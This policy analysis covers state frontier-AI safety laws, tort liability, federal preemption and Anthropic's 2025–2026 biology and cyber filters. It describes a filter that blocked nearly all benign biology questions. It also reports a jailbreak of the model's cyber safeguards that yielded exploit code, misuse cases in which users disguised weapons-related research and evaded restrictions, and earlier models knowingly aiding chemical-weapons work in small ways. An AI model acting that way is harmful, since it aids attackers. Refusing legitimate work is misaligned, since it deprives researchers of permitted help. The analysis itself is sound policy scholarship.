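New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and in 2026 she signed a replacement that dropped the prohibition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation now costs a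 developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines catastrophic risk in the same words as SB 53.

Illinois followed in early July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act uses the same definition but also requires a yearly independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law".

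| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that it happened |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
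| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### Disclosure, adherence and safeguards

All three states require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies protections when a model reaches them, uses outside testers and secures unreleased model weights. New York requires the company to describe these "in detail". None of the states sets the threshold, the share of weapons questions a classifier may miss, or the kind of thief the weights must be secured against. If a company's framework committed it only to refusal training for a model capable of helping with a pathogen,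 and the company kept that commitment, an attorney general would struggle to find a violation.

| Duty | What it demands | Would a weak biological filter breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Disclosure | No |
| Comply with the framework | Adherence to the company's own policy | Only if the framework promised a better filter |
| Publish test results and protective steps at release | Disclosure | No, if the report is accurate |
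| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Honesty | Only if the company misdescribed the filter |
| Report critical safety incidents | Disclosure | No |
| Undergo an audit (Illinois) | A check on compliance with the duties above | Only if the framework promised a better filter |

SB 53 now requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they deploy a new model, and a system card is enough. Google and xAI published their model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 weeks after release. Had SB 53 been in force, both companies would have violated it if those models exceeded its compute threshold.

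The rules on reporting incidents are weaker. In all three states, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Anthropic would not have to tell California about the theft of weights from a model under ASL-3 protection if the thief had not yet used them. Discovering a universal jailbreak doesn't count either. Officials would therefore learn about a biological danger through this channel only after it had hurt somebody. European rules, by contrast, require a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within days.

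California does get some information earlier. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This is relevant to OpenAI, whose framework lets staff use a High model without the misuse safeguards required for public release.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the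 person anyway. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, whistleblowers are the only private parties who can sue under the act. For biological risk, protecting whistleblowers may matter more than the published documents, because outsiders can test a chatbot but can't inspect its developer's security. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but New York's final act has no section on them.

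New York and Illinois have one rule that can keep a model off the market. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the administrative costs. The statement doesn't cover safety. New York could require more later, because its RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's financial services department (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

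### If a company stops applying its threshold

In a hypothetical case, a large developer has promised in its framework to use real-time classifiers for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2026 its tests show that a new model could do this. The company releases the model without the classifiers and tells nobody.

A company that fails to comply with its own framework breaches SB 53. Its release report must summarize its test results and the steps it took under the framework, so it would probably commit a second violation if it left out the relevant test result or claimed to have followed the framework. Fines for the two violations would total at most $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and far less for the largest. Only the attorney general can bring the case, and the office would first have to hear about the violations from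 an employee or an outside tester.

The same conduct would also break New York law from January 2027 and Illinois law from 2028. The company would be more likely to get caught under the Illinois law, which requires an audit by someone with no financial interest in the company. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must describe and explain any material deviation from the law's requirements. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks compliance with the statute's duties, which include following the company's own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

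The company could also have avoided the violation by rewriting its framework first. All three states allow this if the company publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. The company needs no approval, and the statutes set no standard for the justification, so it could apparently just say that its competitors don't use classifiers. Because the 30 days run from the change, the company might release the model under the new rule before the public has seen it. An attorney general could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, and the statutes don't clearly settle the point.

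SB 53's procedure would have changed little about Anthropic's revisions in spring 2025. When the company dropped its promise on ASL-4 and narrowed its insider standard, it published both revisions with reasons, and it could have done the same under SB 53. However, its website called the first revision "minor updates", which might have raised doubts about whether it had disclosed the change "clearly and conspicuously". The law's main effect is that a company now risks a penalty if it weakens its commitments in secret.

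### How a voluntary policy became a compliance document

On December 19, 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers CBRN threats, cyber offense, and AI sabotage and loss of control. It sets out capability tiers for each and explains how the company mitigates the risks, protects its model weights and responds to incidents.

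Anthropic, which had supported the bill, described much of this as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years" under its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could once have dropped these practices at will, but it now faces a penalty if it neglects them. Anthropic says the law ensures that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. A company can still abandon them if it does so publicly.

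Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice, separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. The voluntary policy may go beyond the law or differ from it, so Anthropic can set higher goals there than in the legal document, where it could be fined for missing them. It can also weaken the voluntary policy, which is better known, without necessarily changing its legal obligations. The attorney general might argue that the voluntary policy also meets SB 53's broad definition of a framework, namely documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. Even if that argument failed, the ban on misleading statements would still cover what Anthropic tells the public about the policy.

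The separation mattered eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic replaced the whole voluntary policy with version 3.0. It issued version 3.1 on April 2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes itself as a voluntary framework. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organization GovAI, says that Anthropic moved some former commitments into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it will "strive to advance" but does not promise to meet alone. Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

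Anthropic kept its weapons safeguards while loosening other promises. This fits the conviction explanation, because the company kept its protections against the risks its leaders had called most dangerous. It also fits the substitution explanation, because SB 53 and the European code both name CBRN weapons, and a company facing both would find its promises about those weapons the most awkward to drop.

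### Negligence law

A company that fully followed its framework could still be sued for negligence. Under each state's negligence law, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and the federal turn did not change this. California's and New York's AI acts also preserve this liability, because they add new duties to existing ones and leave existing rights and remedies in place.

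After a biological attack, a victim's family would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the death. A traditional way for American courts to assess precautions is to compare their cost with the harm they would prevent. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a classifier costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $1 trillion and P × L would be $100 million. The company should then have paid for the classifier. With a tenth as many deaths, the figure falls to $10 million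 and the company would have been entitled to save its money. The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well.

Causation is probably the hardest thing for the family to prove. Courts have often held that a deliberate crime like the attacker's breaks the link between an earlier mistake and the harm, though they are less likely to do so if the crime was foreseeable. If a developer wrote in its system card that it "cannot rule out" meaningful help to weapon makers, the family could use that as evidence that the crime was foreseeable. The family would also need to prove that the model made a difference, which the developer could contest by pointing to textbooks, other models and the attacker's own skill. New York's act expressly leaves a developer free to argue that somebody else was responsible.

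*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND report by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers face significant liability exposure when third parties misuse their models, but that courts' treatment of such claims is highly uncertain and may differ from state to state. It also warns that a company increases its exposure if it fails to use industry-leading practices such as rigorous red-teaming and strong safeguards against misuse. By this reasoning, Anthropic raised its competitors' legal risk when it activated ASL-3, because a jury may ask why a company had no classifier once another large company had shown that one works at a tolerable cost.

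Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is more doubtful that ordinary liability gives companies enough reason to be careful. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he points out that a company can't pay damages beyond its assets and insurance, and that after a large enough disaster there may be nobody left to sue it. In the example above, a company worth $200 billion could lose at most that amount, so the classifier would save it an expected $20 million a year in damages. That is less than the classifier's $50 million cost, even though the expected saving to society is $100 million. Weil proposes strict liability for the most dangerous AI activities, which would make companies liable even if they had been careful, and punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of something much worse.

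Unlike the three statutes, negligence law requires real safeguards, but it doesn't define them in advance. It also applied throughout 2025, so the liability explanation fits the timing better than substitution does. The weakness of this explanation is that the companies' knowledge of their models changed that spring, but the law didn't. Test results like those for Opus 4 would have worried a company's lawyers much more than the earlier ones, so liability could have added to the effect of rising capability.

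### Attempts to override the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. On May 22, 2025, the day Anthropic activated ASL-3, the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models for ten years. The bill exempted generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence claims would probably have survived. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

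Between the votes, a manager who kept safeguards only to satisfy future state laws had reason to wait. There was also little state law to prepare for. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January but did not add the duties on frameworks and transparency until July. By then, Anthropic had switched on its protections, and OpenAI had announced that it expected its next models to reach High capability.

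On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, Trump signed an executive order on a national policy framework for AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that the order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws. It also asked officials to draft a federal statute that would override state AI laws but leave some subjects, such as child safety, to the states. Catastrophic risk was not among those subjects.

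An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Preemption requires an act of Congress, a regulation authorized by Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following summer. Governor JB Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability, the Daily Herald reported.

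The states prepared for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. All three states let a developer meet the incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, once the state has recognized that rule. Illinois recognizes only rules that also require independent audits. Under a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that has already produced a safety protocol much like the one the bill describes would count as compliant if it also agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements or entered into a certain kind of agreement with a federal agency.

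By October 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the three statutes. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that together they already amount to "essentially a national framework". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the practical reason that developers operate the same models in these states as elsewhere. Both firms advise businesses on compliance and so benefit if the laws seem important, but the reasoning is sound, because Anthropic, for example, would gain nothing by following one CBRN policy in California and another in Texas.

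The administration's campaign against state rules may have affected the content of the laws more than their number. A law that only requires companies to follow their published policies is harder to criticize as onerous. New York lawmakers dropped the only clause that could have prohibited a dangerous release during this campaign, but California's milder law and company lobbying may also have influenced them.

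### The dates

The table shows how many days passed between each company's main step in 2025 and the relevant dates in state law.

| Step in 2025 | Signing of SB 53 | SB 53 in force | RAISE Act in force | Illinois framework and audit duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates ASL-3, May 22 | 130 days later | 224 | 589 | 954 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent as High, July 17 | 74 | 168 | 533 | 898 |
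| Google publishes the Deep Think card, August 1 | 59 | 153 | 518 | 883 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5 as High, August 7 | 53 | 147 | 512 | 877 |
| xAI publishes its framework and Grok 4 card, August 20 | 40 | 134 | 499 | 864 |

No governor had signed any of these statutes when the companies adopted their 2025 safeguards. Anticipation of the laws could have influenced the safeguards adopted in August, when California's legislature was considering the framework duties and New York's had passed its bill, but it is a poor explanation for those adopted in May. SB 53 requires a company to publish a policy and comply with it, and Anthropic had already published one. Even if Anthropic had foreseen the law exactly, the cheapest way to prepare would have been to make its policy less demanding before it became binding, not to activate the most expensive provisions seven months early.

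## Claude Fable 5 and renewed federal involvement in 2026

The safeguards of 2025 barely affected most customers because they blocked only a narrow range of questions about weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that passed nearly every question about biology to a weaker model, and paying users noticed at once. Keeping a safeguard despite complaints is better evidence of a company's motives than announcing one. But the federal government resumed intervening in the release of AI models that same month, so Anthropic was under federal pressure when it decided how far to relax the filter.

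### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause development if its safety work fell behind its models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this creates no commitment, since any company can do the same.

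Anthropic now publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Since version 3.2, dated April 29, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approves the reviewers. These changes may help outsiders learn how much risk Anthropic is taking, but they do not require Anthropic to stop taking it.

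The company did keep its promise to protect models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. A pause would have cost far more than a filter, because Anthropic could not have sold its best product. The rewrite therefore suggests a limit to how much revenue the company will give up for safety on its own. In February 2026 the federal government was still asking for very little on biological risk, so federal pressure had little to do with Anthropic's decision to keep the filters, though California's law and the European code already applied.

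Anthropic now divides chemical and biological capability into two levels. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, much like the old CBRN-3 threshold without its radiological and nuclear parts, and CB-2 covers help with new weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reproduces the definition of CB-2 then in force. A model reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It would have to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team, since combining published knowledge would not be enough. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short, partly because it was bad at judging how complex an experiment should be.

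On May 26, in version 3.3, Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later it released Fable 5 and judged the underlying model to be below CB-2. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it conceded that without safeguards this model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These judgments are compatible, at least under the April wording, because CB-2 depends on the scale of the damage as well as on who gets the help. Still, this was at least the third time in fourteen months that Anthropic had changed a definition or a promise shortly before a release that the change affected. A reader would have to compare the test results with both wordings to know whether the revision changed the CB-2 judgment.

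### A launch with almost all of biology blocked

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, together with Claude Mythos 5. They are the same model with different restrictions, and anyone could buy Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted organizations. When a classifier flagged a question to Fable 5 as biological or chemical, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Its 2025 classifiers had targeted weapons questions and left most of biology open, but the new ones flagged nearly all biology questions.

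Anthropic gave two reasons for the change at launch. It had become more worried about well-resourced attackers doing high-risk biological research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. As an example of this improvement, it described a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's strongest models did better than specialized protein models, even though they had not been trained specifically for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

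Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains more fully why a narrow filter would not be enough. Vaccine makers often have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, started by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A capable attacker knows this and can present weapons work as ordinary research. Anthropic also cited the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs.

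This was a shift from 2025, when ASL-3 and OpenAI's High level were mainly about novices. Blocking only weapons questions makes sense against novices, who will probably have to ask some of them. An expert can ask about receptor binding or growth conditions instead, so a filter meant to stop experts also has to cover ordinary advanced biology.

Anthropic had not declared that the model crossed CB-2, so the broad filter was not just a response to crossing a threshold. This counts against the narrow form of the rising capability explanation, which predicts that companies adopt only the safeguards their frameworks list. Anthropic tightened its safeguards because of what it had learned about the model's capabilities, but it chose to go beyond the ASL-3 standard it had applied to Opus 4.

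How much Anthropic sacrificed depends on the alternative. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back until the filter was more precise, which would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Compared with that delay, the broad filter was good for business, because programmers and office workers could start paying for Fable 5 in June. It was a sacrifice only compared with releasing the model behind the narrower classifiers Anthropic already had. A company acting strategically might also have preferred an imprecise filter to a delay, though it would have had less reason to make the filter so broad.

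Fallbacks also had fewer downsides than refusals, because the user still got an answer from a capable model and Anthropic kept the customer. Anthropic reported that more than 95 percent of early Fable sessions involved no fallback, but that average is little guide to how often biologists were affected. If only one session in 50 concerned biology, the filter could have interrupted every biology session and the figure could still have been above 95 percent.

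Anthropic had promoted Claude Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers protested as soon as they learned that it rerouted questions in biological and chemical research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) called the over-blocking "a running joke" and quoted one observer's complaint that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Some users reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that sessions had stopped mid-task.

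### The update of August 7

Fifty-nine days after the launch, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier (but not Fable 5 itself) on it, and checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

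In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent across its products. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

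The fall in fallbacks of every kind was smaller, because Fable 5 also reroutes requests about cybersecurity and attempts to copy its abilities into another model. If biology accounts for a share *s* of all fallbacks and nothing else changes, the total falls by

0.85 × s

If the share were 40 percent, the total would fall by 34 percent. If it were 10 percent, as might be true of a coding product, the total would fall by only 8.5 percent. Most programmers would have noticed little difference, but a student or a doctor might have found the product very different.

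Anthropic has described the 85 percent reduction in two ways that are not equivalent. In August it applied the figure to all biology-related fallbacks. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the launch post for the next version, it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests made up 70 percent of biology fallbacks before the update and the rest did not change, an 85 percent fall among them would be a fall of about 60 percent overall. The August description implies that at least 85 percent of the original fallbacks came from requests that Anthropic now thinks Fable 5 can answer, which would mean the first filter was extremely blunt.

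### Loosening or better aim

A company can reduce a filter's false alarms by making it more tolerant, but the filter then also lets more dangerous requests through. The company can also train the filter to distinguish more accurately between harmless and dangerous requests, which may reduce false alarms without letting more dangerous requests through. Constantin's headline describes the update as loosening, while Anthropic presents it mainly as greater precision.

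Anthropic's explanation contains some of each. It describes a safety margin of requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous subjects, which the classifier blocks in case it has misjudged them. At launch, the classifier blocked this whole margin and more. The update moved the blocking boundary closer to the dual-use material, so the margin is now thinner and an error is more likely to let through a request the classifier should block. The new rules and training data also helped the classifier make finer distinctions, which makes a thinner margin defensible.

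Because the first filter blocked almost all of biology, it would have caught almost every dangerous biological question. A narrower filter can at best match it, so some additional risk was nearly unavoidable. The size of that risk depends on the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. Anthropic did not give that share in its August announcement and reported only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content.

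The total number of fallbacks can't replace this figure, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose the old filter rerouted 10,000 requests, of which 10 were dangerous, and the new one reroutes 1,500. Fallbacks drop by 85 percent whether the new filter catches all ten dangerous requests or only five. To distinguish these cases, Anthropic would have to run both filters on the same set of dangerous questions, including disguised ones, and publish the share that each filter catches.

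Anthropic has published similar results for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports an October test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each. With the ordinary safeguards, the filter blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the safeguards for approved defenders, it blocked 46 at some point and four succeeded. With those for approved attack testers, it blocked none, and the model completed 34. The results show how much the filter stops and what the model could do without it. The test did not include a skilled person trying to evade the filter over weeks, but a similar test for biology would answer much of the question about August.

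Other evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases concerned biology, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). In May a user connected with a military research institute asked Claude to draft a grant application for gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project would have made the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Other cases involved orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), the adaptation of bird flu to mammals, and the automated design of toxic venom peptides.

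Anthropic banned accounts linked to the research. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* notes that the company did not allege any intent to cause harm, since similar work can lead to vaccines. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that, according to Anthropic, the scientists had evaded its regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. The scientists' professional expertise supports Anthropic's decision to worry about more than novices. It also means that the most suspicious users and the most valuable scientific customers may send very similar requests.

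None of the five biology cases involved Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but this is only weak evidence that the August filter works. Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months covered. Biology cases appeared about once every eight weeks, so a two-month gap would not be surprising even if the filter had no effect. Anthropic also published only the most notable of the cases it detected.

Rerouting a dangerous question to a weaker fallback model protects people only if that model refuses the question or can't answer it well. In February, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported work toward chemical weapons "in small ways" when operating a computer. Anthropic used later Opus models for Fable's fallbacks and may have fixed the problem in them.

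On balance, the August update seems mainly to have targeted the blocks better. Anthropic removed them from subjects with little connection to weapons and kept them on the three subjects where an expert attacker would most want help. Even after the update, Fable 5's filter covered much more of biology than the one on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. But all the figures are Anthropic's own, and the one that matters most for safety is missing. The European AI Office may be able to see it, since its enforcement powers began five days before the update and a signatory of the Code must be able to justify such a change.

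### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic offers professional biologists trusted access through its Life Sciences Verification Program. Approved users get a Mythos model with safeguards that allow professional research and development, while restrictions in other fields, such as cybersecurity, stay in place. Anthropic promised such a program "in the coming weeks" when it launched Fable 5 in June. By September 1, when it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled the first participants but had not yet opened enrollment to scientists in general.

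Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to bind to 12 biological targets and sent the designs to two outside organizations for laboratory tests. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15 percent in the field. A drug company without access to Mythos 5.1 had to do this work with an Opus model or turn to one of Anthropic's competitors.

The performance gap between the public model and its fallback, Opus 5, also grew with the new release. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5 scored 24.7 percent and Opus 5 scored 29 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent. The comparison is rough because the benchmark covers more than biology and the Fable scores include any biology tasks that Opus 5 completed after a fallback. But it suggests that scientists whose requests were rerouted to Opus 5 lost more capability in September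 than in August.

Anthropic kept the research block anyway. It tested Mythos 5.1 with expert attackers, automated evaluations and an exercise in which PhD biologists worked with AI experts. The model was more capable than Mythos 5 but did not reach the next level in Anthropic's policy, so the company applied the same safeguards as before. When Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, it warned that those in biology and chemistry would still be limited to Opus models.

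Anthropic says that it developed the access program and enrolled the first participants "in partnership with the US government". In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organizations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on extending access to others in the US and abroad. Anthropic does not explain in either announcement whether officials approve individual biologists, advise on the criteria or only receive information.

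Anthropic has been more specific about its cybersecurity program than its biology program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, sets out three levels of access for security professionals. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the least restricted level. That level is for organizations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. The biology program may work similarly, but that is a guess.

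In 2025 Anthropic decided alone which customers could have exemptions from its biology filter. A year later it was sharing at least some of that work with the US government. This helps the company because officials may know of suspicious institutions that it does not. It also gives the government some influence over which laboratories get the best American models, without any law that mentions biological safeguards. Anthropic continued the arrangement with *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a still more capable model that it offered to vetted organizations through the verification programs.

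### The June 2 executive order

A week before the Fable 5 launch, Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It mainly addresses the danger that attackers will use AI to break into computer systems. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains that the order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and to set the capability level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

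Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he worried it would stifle innovation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was to shorten the access period from 90 days to 30. The firm also noted that the order does not mention overriding state AI laws, which had been a priority for the administration six months earlier.

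The order's coverage does not depend on a model's biological or chemical weapons capabilities, so a model that was excellent at virology but poor at hacking would fall outside it. Biden's reporting rule had covered biological and chemical risks. In practice, the difference may be small for the leading models, because a system as capable as Mythos 5 is strong in both fields and government testers with early access could examine either.

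Voluntary programs can still put pressure on companies. Levi and colleagues warned that a developer that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in competing for government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources and early access as a trusted partner. Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials would use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Because the tests and thresholds are classified, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this was happening.

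### The export-control directive

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used much stronger powers and told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called this directive unprecedented. A company that sells through apps, cloud providers and other businesses can't easily verify every user's nationality. Anthropic shut down both models for all customers, including Americans.

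The government's public explanation was short. Anthropic mentioned national security concerns in its statement, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Most of the known details come from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to downplay the problem.

According to Anthropic, whose account is summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, the government imposed the ban because researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the government investigated for two weeks and found that many weaker models could spot the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model they tried could reproduce the exploit, even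 the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

If this account is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they did not already have. The government may still have had reason for concern. Anthropic had justified releasing a model of this class to the public by arguing that its safeguards were robust, and a bypass within days cast doubt on that argument, regardless of what the first people to use it asked for. A second attacker might have asked for something that Haiku could not do. No public evidence establishes whether officials reasoned this way.

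On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations, and soon afterwards it lifted the controls on Fable 5. By then Anthropic had trained a new cyber classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless programming work more often, and users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Anthropic set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

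Anthropic also committed to giving government officials pre-release access to models that advance capabilities in sensitive areas, promptly reporting jailbreaks and patterns of abuse, and contributing staff and computing power to joint research. It has not said whether the government demanded any of this in return for lifting the controls. It wanted "strong regulation" to impose the same duties on all frontier developers, and it had published a proposal for a federal framework that month.

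The episode is the clearest case since January 2025 of federal pressure changing a company's safeguards. After the government took the model off the market, Anthropic tightened a filter even though this visibly inconvenienced programmers, who were probably the model's most important customers. No AI company had reason in 2025 to expect that a single jailbreak could lead the government to withdraw a product, but from June 2026 any company with a powerful model did.

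No public account connects the directive with biology. But the shutdown covered the whole model, and the legal power behind it is not limited to cyber risk. If researchers had shown that Fable 5 would help design a pathogen, officials could presumably have sent the same letter, perhaps with stronger justification. A manager thinking about the biology filter in July would have had to consider that possibility.

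### CAISI and the September accord

CAISI still does most federal testing for biological and chemical risks, under its voluntary agreements with the major developers. The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered, but Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to play a meaningful role in the reviews because it has much of the government's technical expertise. Since June there has been a formal procedure, with a threshold and a time limit, for models that are good at hacking, while officials still depend on what each developer agrees to show them about models that are good at biology.

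After Anthropic published its misuse cases in September, Common Dreams quoted Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on "superintelligent" AI, as saying, "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction." He was right about federal law, but his statement was too broad given the European and state rules.

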